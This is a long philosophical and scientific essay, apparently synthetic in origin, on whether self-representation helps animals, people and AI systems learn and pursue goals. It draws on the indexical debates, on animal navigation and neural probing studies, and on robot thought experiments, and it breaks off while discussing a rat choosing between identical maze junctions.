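# Does representing oneself help animals and AI systems learn and pursue goals?

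## What is self-representation, and what would show that it does any work?

Self-representation is an animal's, person's or machine's use of information about itself. For example, a person may remember locking the door, and a robot arm may register the angle of its elbow. Philosophers have argued about self-consciousness, the most elaborate form of self-representation, since at least the seventeenth century. Cognitive scientists mostly left the subject alone until the 1980s and 1990s, when they began to study it experimentally. People who build robots and neural networks now face some of the same questions about their own systems.

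An agent has to act from one place and with one body, so information about that place and body seems obviously useful. The dispute is over how much it contributes, because an agent already perceives the world from where it stands. An animal that sees food ahead can reach it by walking forward, perhaps without representing itself at all.

A state of an agent counts as a self-representation if it carries information about that agent and the agent uses it as information about itself. The second condition is harder to meet.

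### Oedipus and the leaking robot

Oedipus kills an old man who insulted him on the road, and does not know that the man is Laius, his father. Later he learns that the slayer of Laius will meet a terrible fate. Bermúdez (2024), in *Self-Consciousness*, compares two reports of what Oedipus then knows: that the slayer of Laius is doomed, and that he himself is doomed. Until the truth comes out only the former report is correct, although both concern the same man. So Oedipus had information about himself all along and could not use it as such. His conduct changed when he could, and he put out his eyes. Philosophers call the thought he finally has a first-person or *de se* thought, a thought about oneself as oneself. (John Perry's shopper, who trails a sugar-spiller round a supermarket before he notices the torn bag in his own cart, is a modern Oedipus with less at stake.)

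The word "I" is neither sufficient nor necessary for acting on facts about oneself, so it is not what Oedipus was missing. *The roots of self-awareness*, by Anderson and Perlis, illustrates this with an imaginary robot, JP-B4, which is leaking oil. The robot runs on stored sentences and rules. Under its rules, anything that leaks oil needs repair, and the robot must find anything that needs repair, grab it and tow it to the shop. If the sentence "I am leaking oil" is added, the robot looks for an object called "I" and reports that it cannot find one. But if engineers rewrite the towing routine so that the name "JP-B4" makes the robot drive itself to the shop, the sentence "JP-B4 is leaking oil" is enough to get it there.

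Anderson and Perlis draw a definition from this. A token is a self-representation for JP-B4 if JP-B4 uses it to represent, if it stands for JP-B4, and if any action JP-B4 takes with that token as its object is in fact directed at JP-B4. Oedipus thinks with the phrase "the slayer of Laius", and the phrase refers to him, but when he resolves to punish the slayer of Laius, he goes after someone else. He lacks a connection between the description and his own actions. Anderson and Perlis add that their puzzle does not depend on whether the states involved are conscious. Conversely, a working self-representation does not by itself settle whether there is any experience.

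### A ladder with four rungs

The least demanding way for information to bear on an agent is through a *built-in point of view*, where the information bears on the agent only because of how the agent uses it, and no element stands for the agent. The standard example is the desert ant, which keeps track of its nest while foraging by adding up its own movements, a process biologists call path integration. *Thinking of Oneself as Someone* (Hauser, 2026) describes the result as a distance and a bearing to the nest, such as 200 steps at an angle of 330 degrees. Both values are relative to the ant, but nothing in the pair stands for the ant. The ant doesn't need such an element, because it uses every such pair to steer its own legs. In the terms Hauser takes from Perry, the state *concerns* the ant without being *about* it.

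A *self-locating state* represents where or when the agent is, or which thing in the world it is. Hauser's example is the fruit bat. Experimenters carried bats about 80 kilometres from their cave and released some inside a crater, where they could see no familiar landmark, and others outside it. The bats outside flew home at once. Those inside flew about at random until they had cleared the cliffs, and only then headed home. On Hauser's reading, the bats have a map of hills, settlements and caves in an allocentric format (coded relative to the surroundings), whereas the ant's vector is egocentric (coded relative to its own body). Because the map stays the same wherever the bat is, the bat must locate itself on the map before using it to get home. What the bat sees must be able to update its represented position, and that position must be able to guide its course.

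A *self-model* has more structure. It represents the agent's own body, position or processing in a form that the agent can update and use for prediction. Infants appear to have one, since they can reach for a toy even when they cannot see their hands and arms. Hauser follows developmental psychologists and roboticists in explaining this ability with two internal models. The forward model takes a motor command and predicts the resulting posture, and the inverse model takes a desired posture and produces the command for reaching it. Both need the current posture as a starting point, because the command that brings an outstretched arm to the toy is wrong for an arm lying flat against the side.

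At the top is *first-person thought*, which a speaker would put into words with "I", as Oedipus could once he knew.

The levels are harder to separate in brains than in theory. Hauser describes a model of rat navigation in which one component codes distance relative to the animal but bearing relative to the surroundings, so it belongs partly with the ant and partly with the bat. He also argues that a creature may represent itself as having some properties and not others, such as where it is but not what it has seen. How many of its properties an animal represents is therefore a separate question from which level it reaches. *The modal-modular model of animal self-representation* instead proposes three levels for animals (implicit bodily, minimal self-related and reflective), and concedes that the lowest is hard to tell apart from ordinary sensorimotor control. The same difficulty affects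 any claim that an animal has got beyond the lowest level.

### Information that can only be about oneself

If self-consciousness is the ability to think "I" thoughts, an explanation of it threatens to go in a circle, because "I" is a device for referring to oneself self-consciously. Bermúdez's way out is to start from the information. Some channels deliver information that cannot fail to be about the one who receives it, and he lists five:

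- introspection;
- perception, where it specifies the perceiver's own position and movement;
- ways of representing one's position in space, such as a cognitive map;
- autobiographical memory;
- proprioception (the sense of where one's limbs are) and other bodily sensation.

If I judge that my legs are crossed by looking at a tangle of legs under a table, I might be looking at someone else's. If I judge it by proprioception, the question of whose legs they are does not come up. *A Philosophical Perspective on the Relation between Cortical Midline Structures* uses the example of crossed legs to distinguish knowing oneself "as object", as in the first case, from knowing oneself "as subject", as in the second. Philosophers call judgements of the second kind immune to error through misidentification.

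Vision is on the list because the psychologist James Gibson held that perceiving the surroundings always means perceiving oneself too. As an animal moves, the visual scene streams outward from the point the animal is heading toward. The nose moves across the visual field faster than anything else. Such information is *self-specifying*, meaning that it picks out the perceiver without any act of identification.

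If self-consciousness depends mainly on these channels, it comes in degrees. An animal may have proprioception, self-specifying vision and a rudimentary map, but no autobiographical memory. It then has some of the self-consciousness of a human adult, even without the word "I". Human infants seem to go through a similar stage. According to *How does the developing mind construct a self?*, self-specifying signals guide their actions before they have any concept of self.

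The philosopher Kristina Musholt thinks this view credits infants and animals with too much. In *Nonconceptual Self-Consciousness?*, she argues that perception contains information that concerns the self but does not represent it. The world always appears from the perceiver's perspective, so explicitly representing the perceiver would burden the organism needlessly. She also uses the guarantee against misidentification to challenge Bermúdez, asking why an element of experience that stood for the self could not be wrong. In her view, the guarantee holds because experience does not involve identifying anyone.

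Commenters challenged Musholt with imaginary faculties such as quasi-proprioception, which would let someone feel the posture of another person's limbs just as they feel their own. If such a faculty is possible, proprioception is guaranteed to be about one's own body only because of how we happen to be wired. Musholt accepts that this link could fail in other possible worlds but replies that it holds in ours. That seems right for animals, but it is less reassuring for machines, because their designers choose the wiring. A joint sensor in the robot JP-B4 carries information about only one object, so the robot doesn't need to identify that object. But Anderson and Perlis also imagine a team of rescue robots with direct access to one another's perceptions and beliefs. One robot detects an oncoming train, and another detects a tiger from which it must hide by keeping still. Unless the shared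 information is labeled by robot, the one hiding from the tiger may run. Whether an agent needs a label for itself therefore depends partly on what other information it receives through the same channel.

Musholt and Bermúdez agree that self-specifying information guides behaviour, but disagree about whether anything in the perceiver represents the perceiver. Both would expect an animal to act well on such information, so observing this doesn't settle their disagreement.

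### What a state does, and what it is for

The *functional role* of a state is what it does in producing behaviour or learning. Researchers can test it by altering or removing the state and seeing what changes. A state's present role can differ from the one that selection or training gave it. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, gives the example of a patch of human cortex that handles written words. Reading is too recent for evolution to have shaped the patch for it, and the patch may have evolved to handle faces and objects. Engineers likewise train a network on one task and then retrain it on another, which puts old internal states to new uses. Presumably a state can also persist after losing a role it once had. Some philosophers require a certain kind of history before they call a state a representation,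 but an experiment that removes the state tests only its present role.

Baker and colleagues also point out that solving a maze is a different task from learning to solve it, and information that doesn't help with one may speed up the other. If we remove a signal from an animal that has already mastered the maze, we learn little about whether it would have mastered the maze as quickly without the signal. Testing that requires withholding the signal from the start of training.

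### Necessary, useful, or present but idle

Self-representation is *necessary* for a task if no agent could do the task without it. Establishing this requires an argument that every way of producing the behaviour involves self-representation, and a single agent that produces it another way would refute the claim. Experiments on one species can support only the weaker claim that this animal, built as it is, fails the task without self-representation.

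To show that self-representation is useful, we would compare two agents, or one agent on two occasions, that are alike except for the self-representation, and see whether having it leads to faster learning or fewer mistakes. The result would depend on the task and the body. For example, Baker and colleagues remark that a robot fixed in one place may have no use for information about its own location.

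An agent may contain information about itself that an observer can read off but that the agent doesn't use, at least in the task at hand. This information is *present but idle*, so it isn't a self-representation under a definition that requires use. Showing that it is idle requires evidence that the information is there, and interference with it thorough enough that unchanged behaviour would be evidence that the agent doesn't use it.

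A signal can be very useful for a task without being necessary for it. *Vestibular System and Self-Motion* (Cheng and Gu, 2018) describes an experiment in which monkeys sat on a moving platform and reported which way they were heading, a judgement for which the balance organs of the inner ear supply a signal. After experimenters destroyed those organs on both sides, the smallest difference in heading that the monkeys could detect rose dramatically, then gradually fell. The monkeys also began leaning their hands on the cage wall as they moved about, which suggests that they had begun to rely on touch and the feel of their limbs. They could still judge heading without the inner-ear signal, but they remained about ten times worse at it than before the operation.

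### Why finding the signal is not enough

Most reports of self-related signals rest on decoding. Researchers record from neurons, or from the units of an artificial network, and train a simple statistical decoder (called a *probe* in the case of networks) to recover some variable, such as heading. If the decoder succeeds, the information is present in a form that a simple decoder can extract. But the researchers supplied the decoder, and the rest of the brain or network may contain nothing like it. Baker and colleagues therefore distinguish between carrying information, carrying useful information, carrying it in a usable format, and having an effect downstream. A state may carry useful information in a usable format and still have no effect downstream.

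A brain signal can track a choice without producing it, and this seems to happen when monkeys judge their heading. Two regions of their cortex, MSTd and VIP, carry strong signals of the animal's own direction of movement. *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* compares 129 neurons from MSTd with 88 from VIP and finds that the VIP neurons better predicted the monkey's upcoming choice. Yet when experimenters silenced VIP with a drug, the monkeys' judgements of heading did not get significantly worse. Silencing MSTd badly impaired judgements based on vision, and silencing a third region, PIVC, did the same for judgements based on the inner ear. *Cortical Mechanisms of Multisensory Linear Self-motion Perception* raises the possibility that correlations of this kind reflect feedback from higher areas.

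Mice show the same pattern as monkeys. For *Sensory coding and the causal impact of mouse cortex*, Zatka-Haas, Steinmetz and colleagues (2021) trained mice to report a visual contrast by turning a wheel. Activity related to the animal's own movements appeared across the whole upper surface of the cortex, but switching off regions with light biased the mice's choices only when those regions were visual or frontal. Artificial networks can show this pattern too, and can also have activity that affects the output even though a probe reads it poorly. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a network that counts objects in an image. In its last layers, a probe could read the total with over 90 per cent accuracy from the patches containing objects, but replacing those patches' activity with activity from another image did not change the answer. In the middle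 layers, the probe did poorly, but the same replacement flipped the answer.

Interference is better evidence, then, but it can also mislead. *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation* reports that the brain compensated on two time scales after experimenters silenced an area that tracks a coming decision. Interference may also remove too little. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, examines the common practice of deleting from a network the one direction of activity that a probe relies on. If a layer holds the same value twice, deleting the copy that the probe reads leaves the other intact, and a newly fitted probe finds the value as easily as before. Jiang found this recovery in every case tested in small networks trained to track things like bracket depth. So whether performance drops sharply or not at all after such a deletion, the result does not show whether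 the network needed the information. When Jiang removed directions until no linear probe could beat chance, states that had seemed inert turned out to support most of the task performance. Relative accuracy fell by 0.71 and 0.89 in two pretrained models, compared with less than 0.03 after deleting the same number of random directions.

The silencing experiment likewise supports, at most, the conclusion that VIP does not contribute to this task. Weak electrical stimulation of VIP did not significantly affect judgements of heading in one study, but did in another, while the monkeys were making smooth eye movements. *A Causal Role of Area hMST for Self-Motion Perception in Humans* describes the question of whether VIP has a causal role as not fully resolved.

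Altering an internal state can be a better test of whether a system uses it than removing it, because almost any damage worsens performance, while a false state should produce a particular mistake. This is one reason some philosophers, including Harding in work on language-processing networks, require that a representation carry information, that the system use that information, and that the state be able to *mis*represent. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies the same criteria to neural networks. Desert ants can be tested this way without surgery. When an ant heading home is picked up and set down somewhere else, it walks in the direction that would have led to the nest from where it was picked up. Its error matches the error in its estimate of the nest's distance and bearing, which is good evidence that it steers by that estimate. This result does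 not require any part of the ant to represent the ant itself.

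## Can a goal move an agent that has no thoughts about itself?

An ant may be able to get home without representing itself. But many philosophers have argued that when a person deliberately ducks, goes home or stops to mop up a spill, one of the causes must be a thought that the person would express with the word "I".

An *indexical* is a word whose reference depends on who uses it, where and when, such as "I", "here" or "now". In papers published in the late 1970s, John Perry and David Lewis persuaded most philosophers that the kind of thoughts we express with these words are essential for action. The arguments for this view are weaker than its popularity suggests. The best of them supports the claim that action requires something much simpler than an "I" thought.

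### The shopper and the two gods

Perry once followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket, trying to find the shopper with the torn sack and tell him he was making a mess. The trail got thicker with every lap of the counter. Eventually Perry realised that the sack was his own, stopped, and rearranged it in his cart.

Perry's new belief is surprisingly hard to describe. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. Another description, such as "the only bearded man in a blue shirt", doesn't help, because Perry could believe that this man is making a mess and still go on chasing him. Perry's name doesn't help either, because he might have forgotten that he is John Perry. Every other customer could also believe that John Perry is making a mess without touching the sack in Perry's cart.

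The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) distinguishes two arguments in this story. The argument from ignorance is that Perry could have known every relevant fact that can be stated without indexicals and still have had something to learn. The argument from difference starts from the fact that his behaviour changed when he caught on, although his non-indexical beliefs did not.

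In Lewis's example, two gods live in the same world and know every fact about it. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. (Perhaps they see every part of the world equally well, so they can't work out where they are from what they see.) If a god found out which one he was, he would learn something, even though he already knew every fact about the world. Lewis concluded that some knowledge is not knowledge of what the world is like.

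Neither the example of the gods nor that of the shopper shows that every action needs an "I" thought. The gods example challenges the theory that believing something always means taking the world to be a certain way, and it would count against that theory even if the gods never threw anything. The shopper does act, but his story is about one change in one man's behaviour.

Perry's case of two hikers comes closer. A bear attacks John while David looks on. Both believe that the bear is attacking John, and each knows who he is. John curls up in a ball and David runs for help. If their beliefs about the world are the same, something else must explain why they act differently. The obvious candidate is that only John believes that he himself is under attack.

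### François ducks

In *Action Without the First Person Perspective*, Cappelen and Dever (2017) defend an attack on this tradition that they began in a 2013 book, *The Inessential Indexical*. They argue against the Impersonal Incompleteness Claim, which says that every impersonal explanation of an action is necessarily incomplete because it lacks an indexical component. The explanations in question cite the beliefs and desires that made an action reasonable, and Cappelen and Dever call one *impersonal* if it cites no first-person thought.

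Their main example is François, who is about to be shot and ducks under a table. A defender of the claim would explain this by saying that François believes that François is about to be shot, believes "I am François", and infers "I am about to be shot". He also wants not to be shot himself, and believes "If I duck under the table, I will not be shot". Cappelen and Dever think a shorter explanation is enough:

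- François believes that François is about to be shot.
- François desires that François not be shot.
- François believes that if François ducks under the table, he will not be shot.

They challenge their opponents to say what is missing. Since the Impersonal Incompleteness Claim covers every possible action, a single complete explanation of this kind would refute it.

In another of their examples, Herman believes that Nora is in danger and that she will be safe if the door is closed. He wants her not to be hurt, and he closes the door. None of these beliefs or desires refers to Herman under any name.

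An obvious objection is that everyone else in the room may share François's two beliefs and his desire, yet only he ducks. Cappelen and Dever's original answer was the *Action Inventory Model*. An agent forms intentions about all sorts of people, described in the third person, but acts only on those that match something in his inventory, the range of actions he can perform. "François ducks" is in François's inventory and in nobody else's. Ofra Magidor, another sceptic, puts the same idea in terms of bodies: Jack runs by lifting Jack's legs, and Jill runs by lifting Jill's.

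Critics took the model for a theory of how people act. Cappelen and Dever say they meant it only as a proof of concept, and they add other possible agents. One is an absent-minded executive whose assistants monitor his brain and bring him a beer whenever he wants one, so he never has to know where the beer is or where he is. Another is a god who gets a beer onto the table just by intending it to be there. They argue that a company such as Apple also acts on beliefs and desires, without needing to keep track of where it is.

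Their robot, Robbie, is the most instructive of these agents because somebody could build it. Robbie uses cameras, microphones and GPS to maintain a map with the centre of the earth as its origin. The map includes Robbie as one more object, labelled "R". To put a book on a table, the robot finds the book nearest to R, runs motor routines that close the gap between R and the book, and then moves the book with its appendages. Cappelen and Dever also give Robbie goals, which are target maps that it tries to make the world match. They see no reason to deny that Robbie acts, although they see no sense in which it knows which object it is.

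Robbie may lack "I" thoughts, but it has a self-representation, at least by the definition Anderson and Perlis drew from their leaking robot. The label R stands for Robbie, and when a routine moves R, Robbie moves. Cappelen and Dever anticipate a version of this objection. They reply that if "first-personal belief" just means whatever kind of belief is enough to produce action, then their opponents are right by definition and have said nothing interesting. That is a fair reply in a dispute about "I" thoughts, but it doesn't show that Robbie acts without a self-representation, because the R on its map still does what a self-representation is supposed to do.

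They then simplify the robot further. It could track its appendages without tracking R. If the appendages are fixed in place, it doesn't need to track them either, and can trigger a movement whenever an object appears at a certain location. This last robot is much like the ant. It works because its builders could rely on its appendages staying in place.

### Could François believe that he is not François?

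Bermúdez, whose account of self-specifying information is friendlier to the first person, took up the challenge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scepticism About Essential Indexicality & Agency* reduces his argument to two premises:

1. An explanation of an action is incomplete if someone could have every attitude it cites and still not act.
2. Someone could have every attitude in an impersonal explanation and still not act, because he believes that he is not the person it refers to.

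If François had lost his memory, he might have both beliefs and the desire but still sit calmly at the table, feeling sorry for François. So impersonal explanations are always incomplete.

The first premise is much too strong. In *Understanding 'I'*, a review of the book in which Bermúdez makes the argument, Cappelen and Dever (2017) describe Alex, who wants a drink, believes that there is water in the glass, and picks it up. Her desire and belief explain what she did, even though she could have had both while tied to her chair or paralysed. Magidor also points out that two people with all the same beliefs can do quite different things because of physiological constraints. If the premise were true, explanations that include "I" thoughts would be incomplete too, because someone can have those thoughts and still be unable to move.

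We could weaken the premise to cover only failures to act under normal conditions. But then the argument works only if being mistaken about who one is counts as normal. Cappelen and Dever respond with a parody. Alex would not pick up the glass if she believed that doing so would cause the torture of everyone on earth. If that belief also counts as normal, a complete explanation of her drinking must cite a belief about torture. I think this is a fair objection.

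A better question, from Bermúdez, is why someone would go to collect a raffle prize if it had never occurred to her that she might have won. Cappelen and Dever answer that Alex can lift a glass without any opinion about global torture, and that people may similarly be built to use their hands without wondering whose hands they are. This is plausible for using one's hands but much less so for collecting a prize. People aren't built to walk to the front of a hall when they hear a particular number, so the winner has to connect the number with herself. Some human actions therefore do seem to depend on a self-locating thought, but this is much less than the Impersonal Incompleteness Claim requires.

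The second premise also faces objections. Morgan, in *Temporal indexicals are essential*, applies it to Herman, the man who closes the door. Nora is the only person Herman's attitudes are about, so the premise implies that he will not close the door if he believes that he is not Nora. But he isn't Nora, and knowing this wouldn't stop him from protecting her. A defender can reply that the explanation is missing a step, because Herman's desire for Nora's safety must first give rise to a desire that he himself close the door. Morgan asks why it must. People make a fist by twitching muscles in their arms, but they don't need a desire to twitch those muscles, because their bodies select the means. Closing a nearby door might work the same way, and how far this extends is partly an empirical question.

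Other philosophers have moved the argument from desires to intentions, which they think are always about what one will do oneself. Morgan's counterexample is someone who intends that the birds in the garden have enough to eat, and hopes there will be enough worms that he won't have to spread any seed. If there are, his intention is satisfied although he has done nothing, so it can't have been an intention that he see to it that the birds eat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also points out that the content of an intention to duck might be just "to duck", with no subject.

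### Names that move their owners

Ruth Millikan attacked the essential indexical in 1990, long before Cappelen and Dever did. She thinks that each of us has an *active self-name*, a name in the mind's own code for a person one knows how to move directly. We can write hers as "@RM". When a desire that @RM run turns up in the right place in her head, her legs start moving. She expresses thoughts containing this name by saying "I", but she denies that the name itself is an indexical, because she sees no connection between indexicality and knowing how to move someone. The word "I" refers to Millikan because she is the one saying it, while @RM refers to her in some other way, as an ordinary name might.

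If François has such a name, Bermúdez's forgetful François is hard to construct. He would have to hold the belief and desire under his active self-name while also believing that he is not the person it names, which amounts to believing that he is not himself. Morgan regards Millikan's theory as contentious but thinks that neither Bermúdez nor anyone else has ruled it out. (He has since criticised it, in a paper that defends the need for first-person thought more generally.)

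Sceptics who use this defence concede much of their case, because an active self-name meets Anderson and Perlis's definition of a self-representation. Anderson and Perlis's leaking robot acquired one when engineers rewrote its towing routine. Millikan's argument therefore removes only a special kind of self-representation from the explanation of action.

### Two people with the same beliefs

Dilip Ninan and Stephan Torre return to the two hikers and suppose that Anais, standing near François, shares his two beliefs and his desire. François ducks, but Anais runs for help. Ninan and Torre think the two act differently because François also believes that he himself is François.

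Under the Action Inventory Model, by contrast, only François can perform the action "François ducks". Ninan objects that this is a strange way to sort actions, since we ordinarily say that two people can do the same thing, such as ducking. Anais can duck, so the model hasn't explained why she doesn't.

Cappelen and Dever reply that shared beliefs and desires never guarantee shared behaviour under every way of classifying it. Two people may have the same beliefs and desires, yet only one does something dangerous because only one is in a dangerous place. Cappelen and Dever expect people to behave alike when they share beliefs, desires *and* available actions. They add that we can get almost the pattern Ninan wants by deleting the mention of the agent from people's attitudes before comparing them. François's belief about François would then be grouped with Anais's belief about Anais.

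I think this reply works, but it has a drawback. We want to be able to say that people who think they are about to be shot tend to duck. On the sceptics' account, this generalisation is about people whose belief happens to name the believer. Anyone who wants to predict what François will do therefore has to know that the name in his belief is his own, even though nothing in his head has to register this.

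Torre objects to the inventory itself. In Torre's example, David's trousers catch fire while Susan stands nearby. Without knowing it, Susan has neurons wirelessly connected to David's motor cortex, so she could make him stop, drop and roll. "David stops, drops and rolls" is therefore in her inventory as well as his. She has every reason to do it, but she runs for the fire extinguisher instead. Torre says she lacks the belief that this action is one of her own.

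Cappelen and Dever deny that people must believe they can do something before they do it. A runner may finish an ultramarathon while convinced that she can't. Suppose that David, too, has no belief that he can stop, drop and roll. He and Susan then have all the same attitudes, including first-personal ones, but still act differently. If that difference is left unexplained, Torre's theory leaves it unexplained too.

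I don't find this persuasive. David began by thinking that *his* trousers were on fire, while Susan thought that someone else's were. Removing David's belief about his abilities leaves that difference in place. Cappelen and Dever anticipate this objection and reply that people readily stipulate that two agents share every impersonal belief, yet keep finding first-personal differences between them. But this difference was part of the case from the start.

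Their account of habit gives a better answer. Infants flail about, and when a movement brings a reward, they become disposed to try more of the same. This need not involve any belief about their own abilities. Susan fails to use her hidden link because she has never made a habit of using it. This at least describes a mechanism, and it could also account for David, if he has the habit of rolling when his clothes burn.

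A pair like David and Susan also couldn't prove the Impersonal Incompleteness Claim, which is about every possible action. If the two differ only in a first-person belief, then at least one of their actions depends on such a belief, but the other may not.

### Prosser's regress

In *Why Are Indexicals Essential?*, Prosser (2015) agrees with the sceptics that indexicality itself is not essential, and he doesn't rely on any special kind of content. He considers only a class of actions that humans commonly perform, leaving open whether a god could act merely by specifying how the world is to be. He thinks there is still something that every agent needs in order to perform actions of this class.

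Prosser starts with a creature that lives on a line and eats objects called Os. It catches an O by shooting out its tongue when the O is exactly one metre away. An onlooker who wanted to react at the same moment would normally need to know where the creature is and where the O is. The creature needs to know only the distance between them. It could use echolocation that triggers the tongue when the echo takes a certain time to return. Seeing its own reflection would make no difference to how it caught Os. He calls its representation of the distance *first-person redundant* because an element that stood for the creature would be unnecessary.

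Let R(S, o) be a representation that agent S stands in relation R to an object o, with an element that stands for S. Anyone can have such a representation, for example "the cup is to Smith's left". Let R({S}, o) be the first-person redundant version, which has no element standing for S. Smith might express it as "the cup is to the left". The regress runs as follows.

1. Suppose that Smith wants to pick up the cup, and has only the representation R₁(S, o). He is then in the same position as anyone else who wants Smith to pick up the cup.
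2. Anyone else would have to do something to Smith, such as pushing his arm. So Smith, too, has to act on Smith.
3. To do that, he must represent how he is related to Smith. If this representation is R₂(S, S), it is again one that anybody could have, and he needs a further representation, R₃, in order to act on it.
4. The series ends only when he has a first-person redundant representation. No action of this class is possible without one.

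Prosser suggests that Ian Waterman's case gives us some idea of what acting on oneself is like. At 19, Waterman lost all touch and proprioception from the neck down, though he was not paralysed. He learned to move by watching his limbs, and he found it very difficult.

A sceptic will say the regress stops at the first step. Robbie's map contains R and the book, and anyone could have a copy of it, but only Robbie's motor routines are connected to Robbie's wheels. Robbie therefore needs no further representation of how it is related to R. This is Magidor's point about bodily wiring again, and it shows that the regress could end in a connection instead of a representation.

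Prosser can answer that the connection must carry something first-person redundant. The routine has to turn the coordinates of R and the book into a command to the wheels, presumably something like "forward two metres", which concerns Robbie without mentioning it. Prosser counts as a representation any mental state that we can usefully interpret as having content, and he allows these states to be sub-personal, meaning that they belong to the machinery and not to the agent's conscious thinking. The wheel command may well qualify by that standard, and the two sides would then disagree mainly about whether to call it a representation.

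Either way, the state Prosser argues for is not a thought about oneself, and a built-in point of view would supply it. Perry later described thoughts that concern something they don't represent. The best argument that a first-person perspective is necessary is therefore an argument for something Prosser's tongue-shooting creature already has.

### "Now" is harder to do without than "I"

Morgan argues that the case for "now" is much stronger than the case for "I", although philosophers usually assume that whatever holds for "I" will hold for "now". Suppose someone wants to be at a meeting at three o'clock. If she doesn't believe that it is three o'clock now, she stays where she is. Morgan then asks whether the sceptics' two replies about "I" also work for "now".

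Millikan replaced the indexical with an active name. This works for people because Millikan is the same person all day, so a stable connection between @RM and her legs will always move the right legs. No single time lasts in that way. If "now" expressed one reusable mental name, that name would have to refer to three o'clock at three and to eight o'clock at eight, which would make it an indexical. If "now" expressed a new name at every moment, no name would last long enough for the agent to become disposed to act on it, and it would be a mystery how each name came to refer to its moment.

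Herman took the other route, acting on a desire that didn't include himself. A desire about another time doesn't help here, because wanting at three to go to a meeting at four doesn't get anyone to a meeting at three. Someone could want to go to a meeting regardless of the time, but people who acted only on such desires would do badly, since most things worth doing are worth doing only at some times. Even that desire has to produce movement at a particular moment, and Morgan doesn't see how it could do so without some kind of motor instruction involving "now".

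He traces the difference to what agents are. An agent exists at many times and has to choose one of them at which to act. It doesn't exist across many agents and have to choose one of those. (A program that controlled several robot bodies at once would be an exception, since it would have to choose a body much as we choose a moment.)

Morgan calls this a knock-down case, but I think it is only a good one. He keeps Bermúdez's first premise, which is still open to the objection about people tied to chairs. His remark about motor instructions also seems too quick. A signal to a muscle takes effect when it arrives, so it doesn't need to represent the time. A mousetrap also goes off at the right moment without representing the time. A reflex may therefore work without representing the present, just as a creature can judge how far away something is without representing itself. Morgan's argument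 is much more convincing for agents that plan ahead and keep appointments, because they store an intention with a date and time and need some way to detect when that time has come.

### From reasons to mechanisms

The Impersonal Incompleteness Claim is about explanations that give an agent's reasons, and these can leave out much of what led to the action. Prosser, for example, travelled from St Andrews to London because he had been invited to speak there and wanted to give the talk. That is enough to explain the trip, although he could not have made it without many smaller beliefs about doors, platforms and seats. So even if François's two beliefs and one desire are a complete account of his reasons, his brain may still have used representations of where he was to get him under the table.

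It is just as risky to infer that an agent represents whatever its success depends on, a mistake Cappelen and Dever call the *fallacy of overrepresentation*. To catch a fly ball, a baseball player must run so that the tangent of the ball's apparent angle of elevation changes at a constant rate, but this doesn't show that the player has beliefs about tangents. Similarly, an agent may have to be in a suitable position relative to the things it acts on without having to represent that position.

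I think the sceptics have made it likely that some possible agent could act on its goals without any "I" thoughts, but that doesn't tell us whether people are such agents. Cappelen and Dever say that whether human action involves first-person thought is a question about mechanisms in the head, which research would have to answer. They suspect that much ordinary action involves no such thought, but admit that this view is based on reflection rather than research.

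The Impersonal Incompleteness Claim hardly applies to ants, since it is doubtful whether an ant has beliefs and desires that would make its walk home reasonable. Prosser's conclusion is easier to extend to ants, because the states he requires can be part of the machinery that produces their behavior. Neither side's argument shows whether an animal with a richer self-representation would do better.

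One exchange comes close to being testable. Bermúdez ties the concept of oneself to the ability to convert a position relative to one's own body into a position on a map. In their review of his book, Cappelen and Dever object that this ability weakens when we visit a strange city, while our ability to act does not. We can open the hotel refrigerator without knowing where we are on any map. But we do need to know that to get back to the hotel. Similarly, the fruit bats in the crater could fly, but not yet toward home. An agent seems to need to locate itself only when it can't already perceive its goal or steer to it by a running estimate like the ant's.

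Robbie's designs would also fail in different ways. If an engineer shifted the label R two metres north on the first robot's map, the robot would miss the book by two metres. The robot with the fixed arms has no such label, so it could not fail this way.

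## When is a built-in point of view enough, and when must an agent represent itself?

The robot with fixed arms doesn't need a label for itself because everything it senses and moves is in the same small area. John Perry's 1986 paper *Thought without Representation* describes people in a similar position. The inhabitants of Z-land never travel or hear from anywhere else, and they have no name for where they live. When one of them looks out and says "It's raining", the others shut their windows and call off their picnics. Her remark is true only if it is raining in Z-land, but no part of it stands for Z-land. No part needs to, because the only rain she ever sees and the only windows anyone can shut are in Z-land.

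Philosophers of language dispute whether the place is nonetheless part of what she says. *The Myth of Unarticulated Constituents* argues that the content of "It's raining" doesn't specify a location, and that hearers look for one only because where it rains determines whether they get wet. Both accounts are consistent with the Z-landers shutting the right windows.

Suppose they get a radio that gives the weather for ten towns. A report of rain in Z-land and sun in the other nine doesn't help a listener who can't tell which town she lives in. Like the rescue robots that pool their perceptions, she has to work out which report applies to her.

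Selves work in much the same way as places. In *On Knowing Who I Am*, Perry (2023) imagines two chickens that each see a kernel of corn, walk forward and peck. They are in the same perceptual state and make the same movements, and each feeds herself. Perry calls such states *efficient*, because one state and one response can serve every member of a species. This works because the eyes that see the corn and the beak that pecks it belong to the same hen.

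People rely on it too. Perry's soldier Elwood Fritchey has lost his memory and can't find himself on a list of missing men, but when a nurse brings a tray he knows whose mouth to put the food in. To use the list, he would have to know which entry is his. (Perry also denies that he ever claimed what the sceptics attack, that indexicals are essential to thought and action.)

Hens don't read lists. But an animal with nothing except its own senses can still need to know where it is.

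### Two junctions that look alike

A rat in a maze might face two T-junctions, A and B, that look, smell and feel the same. To reach the food, it must turn left at A and then right at B. A rat that always turns left gets past A but goes wrong at B. A rat that has memorised "left, then right" reaches the food every time it starts from the usual door. But if someone sets it down just before B, it turns left and goes wrong too.

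Now suppose an experimenter tosses a coin to decide whether to set the rat down before A or before B. The sensory input is the same at both junctions, so if the rat's internal state is also the same, it will do the same thing at both. Choosing at random doesn't help, because a rat that turns left with probability *p* turns correctly with probability ½*p* + ½(1 − *p*), which is always ½. To do better than chance, the rat must be in different internal states at A and B.

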